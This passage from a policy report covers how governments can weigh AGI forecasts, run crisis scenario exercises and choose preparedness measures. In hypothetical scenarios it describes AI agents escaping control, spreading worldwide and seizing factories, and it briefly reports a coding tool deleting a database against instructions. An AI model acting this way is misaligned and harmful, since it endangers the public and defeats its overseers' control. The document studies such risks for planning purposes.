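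Forecasts of when AI will arrive should not all be shortened on the assumption that it always arrives sooner than people think. Years of revisions in the same direction do suggest that people were slow to respond to the evidence, and forecasters who can predict which way their next revision will go should make it now. But between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo moved towards later dates and Erdil towards earlier ones. Subtracting a few years from everyone's forecast would have made Kokotajlo's worse.

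### How to discount an interested forecaster

OpenAI and Anthropic already had a commercial interest in short timelines, and in 2026 they had another because both were preparing to go public, according to 爱范儿. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term and sees no downside for OpenAI in using it that way.

Selection also affects which opinions are common inside AI companies, even if everyone is sincere. People who think AGI is near are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and people who stop believing this are more likely to leave. If a thousand employees agree that AGI is three years away, a planner has far fewer than a thousand independent opinions.

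On the other hand, company staff see models before anyone else. According to 爱范儿, OpenAI paused training of its stronger models in the summer of 2026 after a safety incident and held Astra back until new safeguards were ready. During those weeks, outsiders who judged progress by the products on sale were relying on outdated evidence. Staff also know which experiments failed, though they have less reason to talk about those.

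Companies also sometimes make statements that go against their own interest. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called the exponential growth of AI a "warning sign that we need to slow down". A slowdown would cost Anthropic money, although calling a product dangerous can also be a way of calling it powerful.

A planner can estimate how much a chief executive's AGI forecast should count as evidence by comparing how likely the executive would be to make it if it were true and if it were false. Suppose the planner starts with a 10% chance of AGI within three years, or odds of 1 to 9. Suppose also that the executive would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if it were that close, and 60% of the time if it were not. The prediction is then 1.5 times as likely if AGI is that close, so the odds become 1.5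 to 9, or about 14%. If the executive would be equally likely to make the prediction either way, the planner's estimate should stay at 10%.

Now suppose that an independent team with access to the company reports something four times as likely if AGI is close than if it isn't. Odds of 1 to 9 would become 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%. These figures are invented, but they show why a planner should look for people who have the same access as the companies but not the same incentives. METR recently spent three months embedded inside Anthropic, and Patel cites METR's conclusions as evidence that AI is already dramatically speeding up progress at the frontier.

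A planner also has to avoid counting the same evidence several times. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the METR report prompted many of November's new forecasts, including an update from the AI Futures Project. Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, the first-named author of *AI 2040*, for help with significant parts of the research and writing of his essay. Agreement between Patel and the AI Futures Project therefore counts for more than one opinion but clearly for less than two independent ones.

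### The case for a broad distribution

Ord argues that planners should have broad timelines, which spread the probability over many years, rather than short or long ones. One of his reasons is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range. A planner who is sure of 2028 has to believe that nearly everyone who expects a later date has missed something, including people with relevant expertise the planner lacks.

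Many forecasters have broad probability distributions, which get lost when journalists report a single year. In early 2026, Kokotajlo, who is famous for short timelines, thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI as good as top human experts, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. He also gave a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years. Ord calculates that this implied a 28% chance of such AI arriving during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that, and 24% later still. By these estimates, a government that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a two in three chance of preparing for the wrong one.

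Ord's own distribution for when transformative AI will arrive is broader still, with a median of 2038 and an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years.

The weakness of this approach is that disagreement isn't always a reason for doubt. Some forecasters have better evidence than others, and some haven't reviewed theirs since 2023. If a planner averages every published forecast, the distribution will be broad mainly because many of the forecasts are out of date. Ord's numbers predate the METR report and most of what changed Patel's mind. A planner should keep the distribution broad but adjust it when the evidence changes, and should ask every forecaster for an updated forecast.

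A wide range of credible forecasts can also become an excuse for inaction. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as before because the experts also find it credible that it won't erupt. A minister could do the same with AGI by picking whichever credible date is most convenient.

### A worked example

Suppose a planner has two forecasts of AGI by the end of 2029. A group with short timelines says 60%, and a sceptical group says 5%. After discounting the first group for its commercial interest and its selection of staff, the planner gives it a weight of 0.25 and the sceptics 0.75. The combined forecast is:

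(0.25 × 60%) + (0.75 × 5%) = 15% + 3.75% = 18.75%, or about 19%.

AGI might not cause an emergency, so the planner also needs to estimate the chance that it would. If that chance is 20%, then the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 and causes a crisis needing an emergency response is 20% of 18.75%, or about 4%. The 2029 deadline applies only to AGI's arrival, and the crisis might come a year or two later.

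Most of the 19% comes from the forecast of the group the planner trusts less, as is typical when one forecast is much higher than the other. Sceptics therefore can't make the combined estimate small just by giving the optimists a low weight. Even at a weight of 0.10, the estimated chance of AGI is twice the sceptics' forecast.

| Weight on the 60% forecast | AGI by the end of 2029 | AGI and a crisis, if AGI has a 20% chance of causing one | AGI and a crisis, if AGI has a 50% chance of causing one |
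|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10.5% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 0.25 | 18.8% | 3.8% | 9.4% |
| 0.50 | 32.5% | 6.5% | 16.3% |
| 0.75 | 46.3% | 9.3% | 23.1% |

The chance that AGI causes a crisis matters as much as when AGI arrives, although people argue about it much less in public. Raising that chance from 20% to 50% makes the scenario two and a half times as likely. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, who used to lead AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, thinks there is a 50% chance that things end disastrously if companies press ahead as fast as they can. A country can have a crisis without a disaster, so anyone who agrees with Christiano would need a number above 50%.

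The calculation leaves out every crisis that AI could cause without AGI. The hacking incident in July shows that AI systems can already do damage on their own, and criminals don't need AGI to attack a payment network. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a serious AI crisis if AGI does not arrive by the end of 2029. That adds 10% of the remaining 81.25%, or about 8%, and brings the total to about 12%, two thirds of which comes from crises without AGI.

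This also makes the disagreement over timelines less important to the overall estimate. With the same assumptions, someone who fully accepted the 5% forecast would put the total chance of a crisis at 10.5%, compared with 16% for someone who fully accepted the 60% forecast. Their estimates of a crisis differ by a factor of about one and a half, even though their AGI forecasts differ by a factor of twelve. They would still want different plans, because a crisis caused by AGI could be much worse than other crises.

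### When to give a range

A single estimate of 4% is fine for a calculation, but it looks like a measurement, and each of the numbers behind it is a judgement. If reasonable people could give the short forecast any weight from 0.10 to 0.50, and put the chance of a crisis after AGI anywhere from 20% to 50%, the estimate is better stated as a range of 2% to 16%.

A range is better than a single number whenever the choice of assumptions could change the decision. If a measure is worth its cost only when the probability is above 10%, and estimates run from 2% to 16%, a minister needs to know that the decision depends on whose estimate they believe. If the measure is worth its cost even at 1%, the differences between those estimates don't matter, and the minister doesn't need to hear how they were weighted.

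A range can be too wide to be useful, and it lets a minister pick the convenient end. A planner can limit this by saying which assumptions lead to each end. For example, the planner could write that the probability is 2% if you largely discount what the companies say and think AGI would probably go smoothly, and 16% if you take them half seriously and think it could easily go badly. This is longer than "4%", but it lets a minister see the assumptions and dispute them.

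### How far 2026 has moved the debate

The debate changed a lot in 2026. Not long ago, the 5% in the worked example would have been an ordinary sceptical forecast. Erdil, who was arguing for slower timelines in November, now gives a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert by a date earlier than the end of 2029. If such AI counts as AGI, his chance of AGI by the end of 2029 must be at least 20%. Replacing 5% with 20% and keeping the same weights raises the combined forecast from 19% to 30%, and the chance of both AGI and a crisis from about 4% to 6%.

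Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo found no huge difference between their probabilities, and that both thought the situation needed a sensible plan. Their agreement is striking because they used to represent opposite ends of the argument.

Many sceptics remain, and they have a reasonable case. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) addresses a reader's complaint that people who use AI every day at work see nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel agrees that it is "totally wrong" to think a system like GPT-6 can automate all white-collar work, and says that current models are less productive because they are weak at learning. His forecast depends on AI first getting very good at AI research and then fixing its remaining weaknesses. AI has advanced fastest in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Much ordinary work can't be checked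 this way, and AI research may be more like ordinary work than like mathematics. Someone who finds this argument convincing could still defend an estimate of 5%, but would have to explain why Erdil's estimate is four times too high.

### When a tail risk becomes a central case

There is no agreed threshold between a tail risk and an event that a government should expect to deal with. A sensible rule of thumb is to treat an outcome as a tail risk if its probability over the planning period is below about 5%, and as a central planning case if it is above about 20%. Officials should test every long-lived decision, from pensions to the number of teachers they train, against a central planning case. For probabilities in between, how officials treat the outcome should depend on how bad it is and how long it takes to prepare.

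Under this rule, AGI by the end of 2029 is almost a central case in the original example, at 19%, while an AGI crisis is still a tail risk, at 4%. An education ministry might therefore need to take AGI more seriously than emergency planners do, which is roughly the opposite of how most governments divide the work. If Erdil's 20% replaces the 5%, AGI becomes a central case and the crisis is no longer quite a tail risk.

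Christiano's figures would put the crisis itself near the middle of the range of plausible outcomes. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that, unless companies slow down, he sees a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. He also thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control it. He gives pressing ahead at full speed a 50% chance of disaster. If that figure applies to this fast path, the chance that superintelligence arrives within a year and disaster follows is about one in six.

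A planner might discount Christiano's view as an insider's because he recently joined OpenAI's board, although he spoke as a private citizen. He also wants the companies to pause further algorithmic progress until they can secure their models and research secrets, a position companies don't usually want their board members to take. A planner who gave his view a weight of only 0.25, and assumed that everyone else put the risk at zero, would still estimate the risk at about 4% for a single year.

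## Writing scenarios and rehearsing them

A minister who agrees that there is a 4% chance of an AI crisis still doesn't know what they would have to decide if one happened. Planners use scenarios to find out. They describe a few possible futures, have officials respond as if each were real, and note which decisions come up, what information the officials ask for and what they find they can't do.

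Planners first list the uncertainties, which for AI could be a very long list, and keep only those that would change a decision, such as whether anyone could switch off the first AGI. Next, they combine the remaining uncertainties into possible futures. Three questions with two answers each give eight futures, and ten such questions give 1,024. That is too many to rehearse, so planners keep a handful that would require ministers to make different choices. Finally, they rehearse these scenarios with officials, preferably the people who would hold the relevant posts in a real emergency.

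### From thirty futures to five

The Canadian workshop, held in Ottawa on March 26, 2025, is a good example of how to choose scenarios. The Privy Council Office ran it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. CIGI's researchers built the scenarios in *AI National Security Scenarios* from three variables: how quickly AI improves, whether its users can reliably control it, and whether one, two or many developers have the most advanced systems.

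For the speed of improvement, they drew five paths to 2030:

- Stall: AI is barely more capable than it is today.
- Plateau: AI improves, then slows down before reaching AGI.
- Fast: AI keeps improving quickly and is heading for AGI but hasn't reached it.
- Accelerating: AI helps to automate AI research and reaches AGI, which CIGI defines roughly as matching or exceeding people in most or all relevant cognitive capabilities.
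- Exponential: many copies of AGI systems work in parallel and produce superintelligence.

Five paths, two levels of control and three numbers of developers make 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 futures. CIGI kept five.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Can people control it? | Who has the best systems | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Much like today's | Yes | Many companies | Criminals and terrorists misuse widely available tools |
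| Precarious Precipice | Better than people at many tasks, but short of AGI | Mostly | Many companies, adopting at different speeds | Mass job losses, and people gradually lose their say in decisions |
| Hypercompetition | Superintelligent | Yes | Two or more companies or states | War between the owners |
| Hyperpower | Superintelligent | Yes | One company or state | Permanent tyranny |
| Rogue ASI (artificial superintelligence) | Superintelligent | No | Irrelevant, since nobody controls it | Human extinction |

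CIGI preferred extreme scenarios because governments had neglected them. It merged the plateau and fast paths because nobody living through a plateau could be sure it would last. It skipped AGI because it expects AGI to lead to superintelligence almost at once. It assumed people would stay in control of the weaker systems, partly because people adopt controllable systems more widely, which leads to more misuse and dependence. It also kept two scenarios in which people control a superintelligence. CIGI thinks this highly unlikely, but some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

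Each of these choices is reasonable, but a government that rehearsed only these five futures would never fully rehearse the situation where a response plan would help most, in which an AI system has escaped control but people could still defeat it. Uncontrollable AI gets its own scenario only when it is superintelligent, and by then, according to CIGI, it is most likely too late to stop it. Precarious Precipice mentions that people could lose control of AI agents, but it is mainly about systems that work as intended.

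Participants discussed the scenarios in groups. The group given AI Stall concluded that the spread of existing tools would transform national security even without further advances. In the group that imagined an American company in control of the only superintelligence, several people called nuclear war the main risk, because a rival might strike before it fell too far behind. They added that the rival might strike even if it only believed the superintelligence existed. The Rogue ASI group considered destroying the world's electronics with electromagnetic pulses, and accepted that this would cause mass starvation.

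The group that imagined China with the only superintelligence learned less. Some of its members called this "the worst thing that could possibly happen", and the group found no benefits. But when someone asked what Canada would do if American politics changed and the alliance weakened, some participants suggested hoping to be on America's good side when it develops superintelligence. It is useful for a government to find out that it is relying on American goodwill.

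Scenarios also go out of date. In Precarious Precipice, set in 2030, AI agents complete jobs that would take a human expert several hours or days. By August 2026, OpenAI was already demonstrating AI that did a week's worth of a junior researcher's work. CIGI notes that the scenario's date could as easily be 2027 or 2035, so planners can keep the story and change the date, but someone has to check every year whether the date needs changing.

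All five scenarios describe the state of the world in 2030, which suits a day of policy discussion, but none includes an event that a minister would have to respond to within hours.

### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND's exercises adapt an older RAND method called "Day After". They last only two hours and require no preparation, so that busy people will come. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president on security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they debate what to recommend to the president. In the second turn the crisis develops, usually for the worse, and they have to decide again. Afterwards they review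 their first decisions, and some groups also discuss what the government could have done before the crisis began.

RAND sets the scenario 12 to 18 months ahead and tells players to assume that politics, technology and known weaknesses are much as they are today. This prevents them from avoiding the problem by assuming, for example, that the power grid will have been fixed by then.

In the first turn of Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack hits self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

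RAND ran this scenario four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In every run, the players' advice depended on whom they blamed for the attack. If they blamed China, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If they thought the AI agents had acted alone, they wanted quick help from China to lock down networks. A president can hardly mobilise against China and ask it for close cooperation in the same week, so blaming the wrong party in the first turn could rule out the response needed in the second.

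Players also worried that more attacks were coming, and said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive action. This is dangerous because the pressure to act grows before anyone knows whom to act against. Some players therefore suggested measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, including strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

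All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vulnerable infrastructure, but they doubted that the government could do this on a large scale. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Private companies own most of these machines, and many come from abroad, so a shutdown would need the cooperation of firms that the government might never have spoken to.

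The players also had no quick way to analyse an AI model, work out where it came from or tell an accident from an attack. Many pointed out that the people who could do this mostly work for AI companies. And they had no written plan for finding compromised systems, tracking them and turning them off. They thought the United States had neither done the thinking needed for such a plan nor built the means to carry it out.

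Some problems came up only in certain groups. Two groups discussed what to tell the public, and couldn't agree whether citizens should help by destroying dangerous robots or whether this would wreck machines the country needed. Players in only one run pointed out that AI agents that had spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the phones and email everyone planned to use. These differences are a good reason to run the same scenario several times with different people.

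### How much the exercises prove

Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and 11 of them played in the fourth run. Most of the others were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts and only one had worked in government. These exercises are therefore better evidence of what people who study AI policy would recommend than of what a real Principals Committee would do.

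The fourth run helps because all its players were officials. They too disagreed about whom to blame, wanted shutdown options they didn't have, and asked for a private channel to China. But Smith and colleagues don't compare the officials' answers with the analysts', so it is hard to tell whether the officials were more cautious, more aggressive, or quicker to ask about their legal authority. RAND also invited people largely because they worked on AI policy, had shown interest in it, or were recommended by its own AI experts, so the players probably included few officials who think the subject is overblown.

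The design of the story produced some of the findings. If a game hides the attacker's identity, the players will say that they need to know who attacked. If it gives them a crisis with no existing plan, they will ask for one. The finding that responses to different attackers were incompatible is more informative, because it depends on how the options fit together and would still be true if the players had correctly guessed who attacked.

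Smith and colleagues write that RAND also chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger is often described as very large, even though it is unclear how it would come about. The exercises can therefore show how people might respond to rogue AI agents, but they are not evidence that such agents are likely. The team also made small changes to the story and the options between runs, so the four groups didn't face exactly the same problem.

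RAND paid for the work from its own income and from gifts, including gifts made or recommended by Open Philanthropy, Longview, Founders Pledge and Jaan Tallinn, all of whom are concerned about the risks of advanced AI. RAND says that it initiated the research independently and that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Even if that is true, donors affect which subjects get funded. A government should write some of its own scenarios, including dull ones that philanthropists would not think to fund, such as a faulty AI system that stops a million pension payments.

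An exercise by another organisation had a similar result. *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes an event on April 8, 2025, in which participants faced a suspected loss of control at an AI company, then signs of foreign interference and a possible Chinese breakthrough to AGI. Some of them played China and other foreign actors, whereas everyone in the four RAND runs was on the American side. One participant, Peter Huang, said there was "no plan, no manual" for any of it, and thought it seemed impossible to write one that would cover every threat. The exercise took place in Washington at almost the same time as RAND's and drew on a similar circle of people, so it adds only a little independent evidence.

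RAND's later exercises have involved more people. Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. In Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, 119 people took part in ten runs about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. The virus causes a pandemic, and states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI fundamentally changed biological threats or only made existing ones worse, but they still made better disease surveillance and early warning their first priority. People who doubt that AI adds much to the threat can easily accept that recommendation, because surveillance works just as well on natural viruses.

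### Measuring the size of a scenario

Sources define loss of control very differently, so planners need a way to say how large an event they have in mind. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written at Apollo Research, proposes a scale with two dimensions. Severity is how many people the event harms and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI system from doing more damage and to interrupt the damage it has already started.

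A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios that involved loss of control. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic cost. Four of the 12 ended in human extinction, two in engineered pandemics and two in the failure of critical infrastructure. The remaining four were a war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of mass manipulation.

The scale has three bands. A "deviation" causes some harm but costs less than about $1.4 billion. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great expense. "Strict" loss of control means extinction. A 2011 US government assessment counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it caused losses of at least $1 billion, and Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation to get about $1.4 billion.

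They convert the cost of each scenario into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(550 trillion)

The $550 trillion is their worst-case figure. A cost of $1.4 billion gives a score of 62, and a cost of $30 billion gives 71. The scale is logarithmic, so a scenario that costs ten times as much scores only about seven points more. A minister who sees 71 and 78 on a chart might think the two scenarios are nearly the same size.

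The lowest cost among the 12 scenarios is about $30 billion, more than 20 times the national threshold. So the works that Apollo reviewed include several detailed scenarios of human extinction but none of, say, a $3 billion accident. Governments should write some of these smaller scenarios themselves, because a competent response could make the most obvious difference in them.

The scale also has a serious weakness, which its designers acknowledge. They couldn't find separate figures for persistence, so they used the same cost estimate for both severity and persistence. Every scenario therefore gets the same score on both, which hides a distinction planners need. An AI system that blacks out a city for an hour and then stops is severe but not persistent, while one that copies itself onto thousands of computers and does little harm is persistent but not yet severe. Planners would need hospital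 generators for the first and technicians who can spend months hunting for copies for the second.

Planners can avoid this by judging severity and persistence separately, in words. They might place some of the examples in this way:

| Event | Severity | Persistence | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI coding tool wipes a company's database against instructions, as one did in 2025 | Low | Low, because people can simply turn it off | Deviation |
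| Robot Insurgency, first turn | 26 deaths and disruption nationwide | Unknown, because nobody knows the attacker | Deviation or bounded, depending on the cost |
| Robot Insurgency, second turn | High and rising | Very high, because the agents have spread worldwide | Bounded, if people can still contain them |
| Rogue ASI | Extinction | Permanent | Strict |

The first turn of Robot Insurgency is hard to classify because the 2011 assessment used a much lower threshold, $100 million, for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. The same attack could count as a national emergency by that threshold but only as a deviation on Apollo's scale. The persistence of the threat changes most between the turns, and the players have to give up the idea that the crisis will end when they find and punish someone.

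A government's set of scenarios should include at least one from each band. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a shorter summary of the same work, recommends different legal duties and responses for each band, and warns that confusing the bands leads to overreaction to minor failures and too little preparation for serious crises. The scale covers only loss of control, so it leaves out scenarios like Hyperpower, where the harm comes from an AI doing exactly what its owner wants.

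### What the companies rehearse

AI companies run exercises too, some of them jointly with government. In June 2024 the US government's cybersecurity agency hosted a tabletop exercise at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, about a cyberattack on a system that uses AI. Participants said such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

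RAND's players ask how to stop the attack, while the executives in the private exercises that Curi reported ask what happens to their companies once the public is angry. The executives imagine a disaster that begins when a swarm of AI agents breaks out of a company's internal testing environment, or when an outsider finds an unexpected use for a model already on sale. They expect people to blame AI company heads, and President Trump for his reluctance to regulate.

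The planners also assumed that the Democrats would emerge stronger from the midterm elections and try to shut AI down quickly. They expected this to be difficult because many members of Congress don't understand AI, the economy depends heavily on data centre construction, and anyone can already download capable models. The executives know that regulation can't pass now, but they want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe.

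It is sensible for a company to think about this, and governments should notice that companies are doing it. The players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise advise the president, but they don't have to get a bill through Congress the following month. If the companies have spent a year preparing for that month and the government hasn't, the only detailed proposals available to ministers may come from the firms whose product caused the disaster.

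AI companies could also have a conflict of interest. RAND's players wanted them to help find out quickly where a rogue agent came from. If the agent had escaped from one of those companies, its staff would hold the best evidence, but its executives would have the strongest reason to delay handing it over. A government exercise should therefore have someone play the company, with instructions to protect it.

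### How scenarios go wrong

The most common mistake is to treat one scenario as a forecast. Adding detail makes a scenario more believable but less likely. If a scenario has six steps, and each is 80% likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Planners who forget this prepare for one sequence of events and are surprised by similar ones.

The companies may be close to making this mistake, despite OpenAI's denial, because so many of the insiders who spoke to Curi expect a major incident within a year. They may be right, but if October 2027 arrives without such an incident, those who heard the prediction may conclude there was never any danger. And if the first disaster is a pandemic instead of the expected cyberattack, a plan for restoring bank payments won't help much. Rehearsing several scenarios with different causes is the best protection,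 and it helps to change the ending between runs.

Players may also refuse to accept the premise. If the scenario has rogue AI agents taking over factories by next year, a sceptical official may spend the two hours explaining why this is impossible. *AI National Security Scenarios* asks readers to set likelihood aside for a while and consider what they would do if the events occurred. That works for some people, but it is better to write a scenario that sceptics can play without changing their minds. The first turn of Robot Insurgency does this well because the attacker could be a foreign state, so an official who thinks that loss of control is science fiction still has to decide what to do about the power stations.

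Arguments about what counts as AGI are hard to avoid in these exercises, and sometimes they are the point. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), China launches a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, and then an American company says it has already built it and asks for government support. RAND ran the scenario six times. The players had to judge whether the claims were true, and their advice depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to reach it would gain a decisive advantage wanted an aggressive response, even if this meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

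A real cabinet would have the same argument, so it is better to have it first in a rehearsal. If the rehearsal is meant to test something else, such as whether hospitals can cope without the internet, the planner should leave out the word "AGI" and describe what the AI system does.

The last failure happens after the exercise, when nobody acts on what it showed. One group in Ottawa cited COVID-19 as a threat that people had foreseen but not prepared for, and the same may be happening with AI. Participants asked for a new playbook in June 2024 and for a plan or manual in April 2025, and RAND's players asked for a response plan again that spring. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, recommend more wargames, more AI expertise in government and stronger infrastructure. Wargames are by far the cheapest of these, and a government could hold one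 every year without adding expertise or strengthening infrastructure.

To prevent this, someone senior should give each lesson to a named official with a deadline, then run the scenario again with whatever the first group lacked. Smith and colleagues propose such additions to future runs of Robot Insurgency. They would let players analyse and attribute the attack quickly, or give them ready-made playbooks to criticise, to find out which of these would help. Some might not. Players who learn within an hour that the attacker is a rogue AI agent may still have no way to stop it, and a government would want to know that before paying for the laboratory.

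## Choosing what to do now and what to hold ready

A good rehearsal leaves a government with a long list of things it lacked, such as spare parts for the power grid, a way to isolate one part of a data centre, and a law that lets someone order that isolation. The government can't do everything at once, and some measures would do harm if the crisis never came. Planners can sort the list by asking whether each measure would be worthwhile without an AI crisis, and whether there would still be time to put it in place once warning signs appeared.

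The government should start now on measures that are worth their cost even without a crisis. If a measure would be worthwhile only in a crisis but is cheap to prepare, officials should do the slow parts now and put the measure into effect when a trigger is met. If it would be expensive or harmful without a crisis, they should leave it until the evidence changes. The lead times below are rough and would differ between countries.

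| Measure | When to act | Rough lead time | Effect if no AI crisis comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harden water and power systems | Now | Three to ten years | Fewer failures from storms and ordinary hackers |
| Let shops take payments offline | Now | One to three years | Trade continues during ordinary outages |
| Emergency powers to disconnect an AI system | Draft and pass now, use on a trigger | Months to draft, a year or more to pass, hours to use | Little, if the limits on the powers hold |
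| Tools to isolate one AI system in a data centre | Install now, use on a trigger | One to two years | Some help against ordinary malicious software |
| National limits on AI development | When the evidence changes | A year or more for a new law | Later medicines and slower growth |
| International limits with inspections | When the evidence changes | Several years | The same, in more countries |

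Holding a measure ready often means doing most of the work in advance. If parliament needs a year to pass emergency powers and the government will get only two months' warning, the law has to be in force before the warning comes.

Lead times also make it risky to postpone limits on AI development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) recommends asking whether, for any AI policy, the evidence is likely to arrive before the harms or benefits become permanent. The evidence may not arrive in time for an international limit that takes years to negotiate. A government that opposes such a limit today could still draft the treaty and pay for research on inspections. Someone who thinks disaster is as likely as not would impose the limit now, which is reasonable given that estimate.

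### Jackson's case for resilience

Jackson's July 2026 essay for RAND gives even governments that expect AI to go well a reason to start building resilience. Jackson sets aside human extinction and limitless abundance and considers a world where AI accidents are common. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and that leave little time to correct errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such accidents more likely in systems that are already complex, such as power grids and supply chains.

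Jackson describes four futures. AI brings large benefits in all of them, but the harm from accidents ranges from small to far greater than the benefits. The first country to build advanced AI would benefit sooner, but a rival that handled accidents better could overtake it. In Jackson's example, the runner-up suffers 5% less harm from accidents.

Some invented figures show when that would matter. Suppose AI is worth $100 billion a year to each country before accidents, which cost the leader $95 billion a year and the runner-up 5% less, or $90.25 billion. The leader then gains $5 billion a year and the runner-up $9.75 billion, so a runner-up that starts three years late matches the leader's total gains a little over six years after the leader began. But if accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, the same 5% reduction is worth $1 billion a year, and catching up takes 243 years. The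 argument about national advantage is therefore strong only if accidents cancel out most of AI's benefits. Jackson accepts that resilience matters less in the milder futures.

The practical proposals don't depend on this race. Firms could cap the number of orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake doesn't lead to thousands of purchases. Infrastructure operators could keep the ability to run their systems by hand. Local officials could find out whether they may cut power to a data centre that is disrupting the grid, since their authority to do so is much less clear than it is for a building on fire. Jackson warns that unless officials have prepared with local AI firms, they could work out what to shut down too late for it to help.

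Most of these measures, like the steps some Robot Insurgency players suggested, work no matter who caused the incident, and many would also help against ordinary failures. But maintaining manual systems alongside automated ones costs money, and a firm may not bother to protect itself if it expects trouble to spread from a careless supplier anyway. Hardening can therefore be worth the cost to a country but not to any single company, in which case the government has to pay for it, require it or persuade firms to act together.

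### Robust decision making

Planners usually predict the future and then choose the best action for it. Robust decision making starts with a plan and looks for futures in which it fails. RAND's *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), the first full application of the method to long-term policy, defines a robust strategy as one that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, divide the work into four steps:

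1. The people involved agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that make the plan fail.
4. They compare ways to fix those weaknesses, then repeat the process until they have a plan that everyone can accept.

In 2007 RAND did this for a water agency in Southern California, whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 simulated futures. It generally failed when rain and snowfall dropped by at least 10%, noticeably less of it soaked into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected, all in the same future. The analysts then kept the same early actions but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and respond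 if it grew too large, which cut the failures to about 30. The agency also chose to invest early in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which cut them to 25.

Most of the improvement came from agreeing in advance to check and adjust the plan. Customers who doubted climate change also supported the plan, which is encouraging for anyone trying to write an AI plan that sceptics can accept.

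Water planners, though, can test their models against decades of records, whereas nobody has a comparable model of an AI crisis. Counting failures also doesn't estimate their probability, so 120 failures in 200 runs didn't mean that the plan had a 60% chance of failing. The 2003 study warns that the method is most vulnerable when the set of futures isn't varied enough. A government can still ask what would make its AI plan fail, but it shouldn't put much weight on the number of simulated futures in which the plan fails.

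The method can also show which disagreements matter. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. Two government agencies estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. Lempert and colleagues varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money if Congress paid almost any amount of compensation. A finance ministry could make the same mistake with AI if its estimates left out the bailouts that voters would demand after a disaster.

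### Adaptive pathways

A related method helps planners decide the order in which to take measures. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) recommends committing to short-term actions within a framework that guides later ones. The approach grew out of Dutch water management, where officials had to update plans that relied on old climate scenarios after new ones appeared in 2006. Dutch researchers wanted plans that depended less on any particular scenario, so they first asked under what conditions each measure would stop working, and used scenarios only to estimate when that might happen.

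A planner first sets a target and finds the point at which present measures will no longer meet it. The planner then lists the measures that could take over and works out when each of those would fail too. This gives several possible routes, some of which rule out others. The planner chooses first steps that keep good routes open, then watches for signs that it is time to switch to the next measure.

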